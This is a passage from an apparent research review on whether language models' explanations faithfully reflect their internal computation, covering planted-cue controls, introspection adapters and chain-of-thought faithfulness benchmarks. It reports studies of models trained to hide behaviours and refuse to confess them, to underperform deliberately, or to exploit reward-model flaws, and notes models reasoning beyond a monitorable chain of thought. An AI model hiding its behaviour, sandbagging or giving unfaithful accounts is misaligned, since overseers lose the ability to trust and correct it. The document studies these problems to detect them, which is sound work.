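He later added Llama 3.2 1B, which followed the cue much less often (29.7 percent) and also named it in at most 1.8 percent of its explanations.

The explanations clearly left out an important cause. The model may have constructed a reason from the question and the answer without using the cue, or the cue may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. Either process would produce the same text, so Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence inside the models.

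### Three kinds of evidence that fall short

Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a network uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh argues that each kind can appear even when the network doesn't use the information, and tests each with a control.

*Attribution* means finding the parts of a network that account for most of an effect. Removing a few attention heads may greatly change the explanation because they carry the cue, or because the model needs them to write fluent text. A random set of parts of the same kind from the same layers serves as a control to help distinguish these cases. In one group of questions, the top parts accounted for 2.42 times as much of the effect as the random set. In a separate group, the ratio was 1.85, below the preset minimum of 2.

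A second approach is to transplant activity from the run in which the model answers into the run in which it explains, and see whether the explanation changes. A change alone doesn't show that the activity carried the cue across, because any foreign activity can disturb a network. Eftekharizadeh therefore also transplanted activity from a run with a different cue. The original cue's activity shifted the model's predictions by 0.194 and the other cue's by 0.189, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue in the prompt.

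He traced these nearly equal shifts to a misalignment that had placed activity from the cue's words onto words of the question. Once he corrected it, he could not distinguish the effect of the cue's identity from zero. Transplanting activity from a prompt that recommended a nonexistent option still had a large effect, so a transplant can change a lot without carrying any relevant information.

*Decodability* means that researchers can read the information from the network's activity. Eftekharizadeh could decode the cue almost perfectly in all the models. This is unsurprising, because the cue is still in the prompt when the model explains its answer, and the network's early layers represent the words in the prompt. The cue was about as easy to decode in Llama 3.2 1B as in the 3B model, although it influenced the smaller model's answers less than half as much.

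To test whether the decodable information still affected the explanation, he removed the direction that encoded the cue in Llama 3.2 3B. This shifted the model's predictions for the first word of its explanation only 0.28 percent as much as changing the cue did. The shift was statistically clear, and larger than the shift from removing a random direction with similar geometry.

### The scrambled-label control

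The random direction is a weak control because it was not fitted to the data, and the fitting procedure could itself produce a direction with some effect. Eftekharizadeh found the real direction by comparing runs in which the cue named different options, so he repeated that procedure with scrambled labels. If the cue named B in one version of a question and D in the other, the control might label them A and C, then use new random labels for the next question. The resulting direction comes from the same activity and calculations, but its labels have no consistent relation to the options the cue named.

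Passing the test required the scrambled direction to reproduce less than half of the real direction's effect, even at the upper end of the margin of error. In Llama 3.2 3B, it reproduced 61 to 76 percent, well above that limit. The two directions changed the activity by similar amounts, so a larger intervention doesn't explain the result. Subtracting the scrambled direction's effect from the real direction's leaves only about 0.1 percent of the effect of changing the cue.

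The control may be too strict. A scrambled direction is still a mixture of real differences between runs with different cues, so removing it could also remove some information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares. He calls the control a stress test and does not claim it isolates the cue's identity.

### "Not established" and "absent"

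A failed control shows that a piece of evidence was not good enough, but the explanation may still have used the cue, so Eftekharizadeh records the result as "not established".

His main intervention changed a single direction, at one token, in one layer. The cue could affect the explanation through a different direction, through several tokens together, or through a nonlinear pattern. He also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, usually an early one (layer 2 in Llama 3.2 3B). The model may use the cue somewhere else. Choosing the layer with the largest effect would have made a false success more likely.

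An experiment on Llama 3.2 1B met all the criteria set for it, but the result was still inconclusive. The experiment replaced the activity for one cue with the activity for another, instead of removing it. Using the real direction changed the activity about three times as much as using the scrambled direction and about twelve times as much as using the random direction, so the difference in effect could be due to the size of the change alone.

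The model always explained the same answer, so changing the cue from B to D also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. Even a clear effect would not have shown which change the model responded to. Fixing the answer also meant that some explanations were for answers the model would not have chosen.

### Running the tests on arithmetic

None of these researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers or looked up an entry in a table. Both designs could work on such tasks, but only with questions that the model could not answer from general knowledge.

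Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes on calendar questions would be a good starting point for the observer test, because the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into a month. Researchers could ask Llama 3.1 8B whether its mistake was in the addition or the conversion, then show Llama 3 8B the problem and the wrong answer and ask it the same question. They could check both models' answers by patching, although a patch that fails to recover the correct sum doesn't prove that Llama 3.1 8B added wrongly. Patching recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of interventions on wrong answers, so always answering "conversion" would be right about that often. Llama 3.1 8B's self-reports would be informative only if they were more accurate than both that baseline and Llama 3 8B's answers.

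For the lookup with a hidden subtraction, the guess rate is measured on the model before training. A second model trained on the first model's answers would be a fairer comparison, since it could learn the subtraction from them. As with the hidden preference weights, though, even a report more accurate than the second model's might describe only the function the first model computes, not the steps it uses.

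Interventions are harder to interpret in plain addition because a model can construct an explanation almost entirely from the two numbers and the answer. Researchers could suppress the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, keep 95 as the written answer, and see whether the explanation changes. If the explanation still described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, it might be based on general knowledge or on activity that the researchers had not suppressed.

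The lookup allows a cleaner test. Suppose the first table gives the numbers 9 and 4, and the second lists both 5 and 8 as green. The model should subtract 4 from 9, look up 5, and answer "green". Researchers could tell the model the rule in advance, so that it can discuss the task, and then replace the activity that represents the difference with activity from a problem where the difference is 8. The answer would still be "green", and nothing in the text would suggest that the model had looked up 8. If the model's explanation gave 8 as the number it looked up, that explanation would have to depend on the altered activity.

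Researchers would first have to use tables where 5 and 8 have different colours to confirm that the patch changes which entry the model looks up. They would also need a scrambled version of the patch that changes the activity by the same amount. Finally, they should ask the patched model to do something unrelated, such as name any number below 20. If it answered 8 again, the patch might simply have made the model more likely to write "8".

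## How far the results carry over to tasks without a known algorithm

People usually want a model to explain decisions such as why it rejected a job applicant or thinks a patient has heart disease, and nobody has recovered the algorithm behind such decisions. Audits of sums, sorting and mazes therefore matter mainly if the way models explain these tasks helps predict how they explain others. The two kinds of task differ in several ways, and there is some evidence about how much each difference matters.

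### Where the tasks differ

False explanations might be more common for addition than for decisions with no textbook method, because a model explaining a sum can recite the method taught at school, which is not how it adds. But many decisions have stock explanations too. Mayne and colleagues asked models about a car that could either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

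The principle is as familiar in ethics as carrying is in school arithmetic, but GPT-5.2 evidently did not decide by it. Across all models, explanations of such dilemmas gave observers only 6.0 percent of the possible improvement in predicting the model's other answers, compared with 42.8 percent for questions about diabetes. Diabetes also has stock explanations, such as high blood sugar, but in that case the stock explanation may be the true one. How much an explanation helps observers probably depends on whether it fits what the model does, not on whether it is a stock one.

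Many of the arithmetic and lookup results also come from models that answered in a single forward pass, while current models often write long reasoning before they decide. This difference seems to matter less than one might hope. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they gave observers the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user, and more reasoning brought only limited gains. Models are also doing more reasoning without writing it down, and in this respect their open-ended decisions are becoming more like arithmetic done without written steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

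Larger models give fewer misleading explanations, but only up to a point. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their observer models to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1 percent of cases for Qwen3 0.6B and 7.4 percent for Qwen3 32B, compared with 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Explanations became steadily more useful with size across the six Qwen3 models, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Failures in very small models are therefore a poor guide to larger ones, but there is little reason to assume that the failures of medium-sized models disappear with scale. These results are about predicting a model's behaviour, and explanations of its steps might improve differently.

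### Unable or unwilling

A model that gives a false explanation may lack the information or may have it and not report it. A model has no obvious reason to conceal how it does arithmetic, but it might have one when it makes a decision about a loan. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a way to distinguish these cases. They inserted a phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" when "secretly" is added before "stayed late". A faithful explanation should mention the inserted phrase if it changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise.

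Cheah and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to predict whether a phrase would change their answer. The correlation between predictions and actual changes rose from near zero to over 0.66. But the models still had difficulty mentioning the phrases they could identify as influential when they explained their answers. Only reinforcement learning that rewarded them for mentioning the right phrases fixed this, bringing the correlation between influence and mention to 0.664 on familiar datasets and 0.691 on a held-out one.

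"Unwilling" is too strong a word for models that had never learned to put such information into an explanation. The predictions also may not reflect self-knowledge, because anyone might guess that "secretly" would matter. But the experiment shows that a bad explanation is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. The models in the four-task study that could not state the subtraction rule may also have had the rule without having learned to put it into an explanation.

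The training did not transfer well. After Llama 3.1 8B learned to mention inserted words, it got somewhat better at mentioning a user's opinion when the opinion had swayed it. Training on opinions did not help with inserted words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. If faithfulness about one kind of inserted text doesn't reliably extend to another, we should be cautious about assuming that faithfulness about sums extends to medical decisions.

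Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models were hiding social bias when they explained their answers to questions about whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. If models were doing this, their explanations should have misled most often when the second person differed from the first in sex or race, but these differences had no effect. A difference in education level made highly misleading explanations about one and a half times as likely. This suggests that models have trouble describing how they use relevant information, rather than that they are hiding bias.

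### A transfer test with implanted behaviours

The clearest test of transfer uses models that researchers trained to behave in particular ways. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 682 copies of a model (Llama 3.3 70B for most experiments), giving each a known behaviour. One copy mentioned tidal pools whatever the topic, another added mistakes when asked to correct spelling, and a third always recommended the cheapest home.

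They then trained a single adapter to work with any of the copies. With the adapter attached, a copy should describe its own behaviour when asked a general question, such as whether it did anything unusual with certain kinds of prompt. In a second stage of training, they rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. Because every copy used the same adapter and got the same kind of question, the adapter could learn a list of likely behaviours, but the information about which one applied had to come from the copy.

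The researchers tried the adapter on models that other teams had designed and trained in very different ways. These included the 56 models in AuditBench. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and was trained not to confess to it.

| Models | Hidden behaviour | What the adapter revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 AuditBench models | One of 14 behaviours per model | The right behaviour at least once for 50 models |
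| Nine models trained on encrypted text | Answering harmful requests written in a cipher | That they comply with harmful requests, at least once for seven models, but not the cipher |
| A model trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model, which scores answers during training | 52 habits that serve one goal | 16 habits, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the goal |
| Two models trained to underperform deliberately | When they underperform | Not the circumstances, but some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies |

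In another test on AuditBench, an AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59 percent of runs with the adapter, 53 percent with the next best tool, and 44 percent with the best tool that read the model's internal activity.

These results show that an ability to report learned behaviour can carry over to behaviour learned in a very different way. However, in experiments with the smaller Qwen3-14B, adapters trained on seven categories of behaviour got 64.4 percent of reports right for new behaviours from those categories, but only about 10 percent on AuditBench, where accuracy levelled off. Someone who had tested the adapters only on behaviours like those in their training would have greatly overestimated how well they worked elsewhere.

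False reports are the main practical problem. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama model, which had no implanted behaviour, it often described behaviours from the adapter's training set. An adapter also reported deliberate underperformance in 15.8 percent of replies for AuditBench models, although none had been trained to do this. Suppose one model in ten underperforms deliberately and an auditor asks each model once. True reports of underperformance would make up 3.3 percent of all replies and false ones 14.2 percent, so fewer than one report in five would be right. The auditor could do better by asking each model many times and comparing the rates.

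The adapter's training data also influenced its reports. Adding a category of harmless behaviours to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. The researchers suggest that this training had biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. A report can be correct because it matches such a bias, which is another form of the guess-rate problem.

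Most behaviours in deployed models come from ordinary training rather than narrow fine-tuning, and Shenoy and colleagues took a step towards testing reports of such behaviours. For two AuditBench behaviours, they compared models that acquired the behaviour after the adapter's training with models that had it from the start. Reports were correct 22 and 26 percent of the time for the first group, but only 8 and 10 percent for the second. The adapter evidently reports recent changes more reliably than behaviour that was there all along. Both behaviours still came from fine-tuning, so reports of behaviours acquired in a model's original training could be even less reliable.

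Describing a behaviour is also different from describing the algorithm that produces it. "I add mistakes when asked to correct spelling" describes which outputs go with which inputs, but not how the network produces the mistakes. For the model with 52 habits, the adapter revealed many of the habits but not the goal that explained them. Even a single fixed pattern added to one layer of Qwen3-14B raised the rate of correct reports to 2.4 times the rate without any adapter. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the information was already present in an easily accessible form. As with functions such as 3*x* + 2, though, information that identifies a behaviour need not include the steps behind it. The researchers do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense.

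Researchers could test an adapter on steps by implanting different methods that give the same answers, such as two ways of sorting a list. They could then try the adapter on a task whose method was not in its training data.

### Predicting other answers

Without a known algorithm, researchers need another standard for judging an explanation. Mayne and colleagues used the model's answers to slightly different questions. They drew 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as breast cancer, staff turnover and bank marketing. Most of the datasets were based on real records, so the differences between paired cases were realistic, unlike those created by inserting random words into a sentence.

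The advantage of self-explanations over explanations by models from other families was small:

| Model family | Possible improvement delivered by its own explanations | By other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model with no access to the first model's internals could provide between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit. Most of what these explanations convey seems to be general knowledge about which factors matter in a decision, which is also what Nisbett and Wilson's participants and observers drew on.

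The test also cannot distinguish one algorithm from another. If a model adds correctly and says that it carried the 1, an observer can predict its other sums perfectly without reading the explanation, so the formula for the improvement becomes 0 divided by 0. If the model made mistakes, an explanation could earn a high score by identifying which sums were wrong, even if the reason it gave was wrong. The test measures whether an explanation describes the function, which is often what a user needs, but an explanation could pass and still misdescribe the steps.

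Its other weaknesses are more practical. The main results cover only questions with two possible answers, and they depend on which altered cases the researchers choose and how capable the observers are. Because Qwen3-32B answers inconsistently, even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would achieve only 77.8 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 35.6 percent for the model's explanations. A good average score can also hide the 5 to 15 percent of explanations that mislead every observer.

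*Position* makes agreement between a model's descriptions and its behaviour an explicit goal of training. Training could change either one to match the other. If it changed the behaviour, GPT-5.2 would learn to leave the car on course whoever was in its path. Users could then rely on the stated principle, but they still wouldn't know how the model applied it.

### Labels for faithful reasoning

Another substitute is to have people read chains of thought and label them as faithful or unfaithful. FaithCoT-Bench does this for more than 1,300 chains by four models, on questions about logic, maths, biology and common misconceptions. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies here, since people cannot tell from the text alone what produced an answer. In an example from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered E to a maths problem,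 but after a hint that the answer was B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. A labeller who saw only the derivation would have no reason to call it unfaithful.

The labels also depend heavily on whether the answer is right. Of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful, 69 percent led to wrong answers. A detector given only whether each answer was right would score an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.5 for guessing. GPT-4o mini, which was given the chains but not the right answers, scored 0.782. It scored 0.830 on chains with correct answers but only 0.679 on those with wrong ones. High scores on this benchmark can therefore come partly from spotting mistakes.

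Angdembay and colleagues also found that the benchmark's documentation disagreed with its data. Each chain has one of four codes, which record whether its reasoning is faithful and whether its answer is right. The documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The maintainers corrected it on 27 July 2026, after a public report earlier that month. The labels themselves were unaffected. With a known algorithm, researchers would have found such an error sooner, because they could have checked a few cases themselves.

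The labels disagree more seriously with a common test of faithfulness, which removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large change is supposed to indicate that the model relies on its steps. The test scored 0.349 against the human labels, which is worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can recover the answer when a step is missing if it really solved the problem, but not if it built its reasoning around an answer. The test failed in the same way on chains where a hint had demonstrably changed the answer, which counts against the test more than against the labellers.

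Researchers can avoid human judgement by producing unfaithful reasoning on purpose. BonaFide, a benchmark by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), appears to do this. Angdembay and colleagues describe its standard as constructed ground truth and report that tests which alter the reasoning scored below chance on BonaFide too.

Unfaithful reasoning produced deliberately may not resemble unfaithful reasoning that occurs naturally. Angdembay and colleagues told models to state an answer first and then write reasoning for it, and trained probes to detect this reasoning. The probes could not detect reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on cases where a hint had changed the model's answer could, but only for some models and datasets.

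Methods that detect unfaithfulness from internal activity also perform differently on the two kinds of label. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on words read from the model's activity as it reasoned. With Qwen3, the classifier was right 85.2 percent of the time on BonaFide, averaged over faithful and unfaithful chains, compared with 58.1 percent for a model that judged the text. A simpler probe on the last token of the reasoning reached 81.9 percent on BonaFide but only 56.1 percent on FaithCoT-Bench's logic questions. This gap may arise because the constructed labels are cleaner, or because the construction leaves a trace in the activity that has little to do with faithfulness.

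### Translating internal activity into text

Recovering algorithms for more tasks might solve the problem, but the teams best placed to do this have largely turned to other work. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more priority to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable, but it is not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

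Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, the dispute over whether Llama's arithmetic neurons carry out an algorithm shows that understanding neurons is only part of the task.

Translators have a problem of their own, which is that nobody can usually check the translation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a piece of internal activity into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activity. The measure of success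 is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / variance of the activity)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average. Their translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure does not require the text to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this with Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, both copies learn from another model's guesses about what the activity contains, and in one experiment the researchers had that model write false guesses. The resulting translator scored 0.68, close to an ordinary translator's 0.70, although 99.3 percent of its claims did not fit the text Qwen was reading. Even for the ordinary translator, training reduced the share of claims that fitted the text from 21 to 7.6 percent. False text may score this high because most of the score depends on naming the last token correctly, which both translators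 usually did.

Anthropic's translator for Claude Opus 4.6 was considerably better. Its claims about the general theme fitted the text 64 percent of the time, but its claims about details did so only 24 percent of the time. An auditor checking an account of a calculation needs accurate details, such as whether the model carried the 1, and learns little from being told that the model is doing arithmetic.

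### Calibrating translators on known tasks

Claims about the text are easy to check, unlike claims about what a model is working out. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly verify whether Claude believed it was being tested, because there is no independent record of its beliefs. Instead, they checked that the translator reported this belief more often on artificial tests than in real conversations. Tasks with known algorithms would allow a stricter check, because researchers know which intermediate values should appear and where.

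Earlier tracing had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the word "rabbit" in advance when writing a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same rhyme with Claude Opus 4.6 and translated the model's internal activity into text, which described the same plan. They then edited the text to refer to a mouse, converted it back into activity and added the resulting change to the model's activity. This altered the rhyme about half the time. A study of activation verbalizers on maths problems is closer to a test on known steps. It found that the verbalizers could not reliably reveal a model's reasoning in a single forward pass.

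Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used intermediate values to compare versions of a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. This tool, which Wang, He and colleagues' classifier relies on, translates a model's internal activity into a list of single words that the activity makes the model more likely to write. A new version identified the values that models used in their reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. The results are preliminary, but they show how researchers can use known values to design a tool as well as to evaluate it.

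Calendar questions in Llama 3.1 8B would make a good test for a full translator. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 8 and 6 to get 14, so a translator applied at the right layer should mention 14. But the activity also contains the 8 and the 6, and a translator that is itself a language model could add them, just as a probe can learn to do a calculation that the network has not done. Researchers could check for this by applying the translator to an earlier layer, before the model has computed the sum. If the translator still mentioned 14, it would be doing the addition itself. They could also patch in the activity for a sum of 15 and see whether the translation changed, using a scrambled patch as a control, as in the planted-cue study.

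If a translator passed an audit on arithmetic, researchers could place some trust in its explanations of arithmetic, but not necessarily in its explanations of motives or medical judgements. The introspection adapters did far better on familiar kinds of behaviour than on AuditBench, and a translator might show a similar gap. Researchers can measure this gap using only tasks with known algorithms, by calibrating a translator on calendar questions and then testing it on table lookup or mazes. If its accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the next, they would have little reason to rely on its explanation of a diagnosis.
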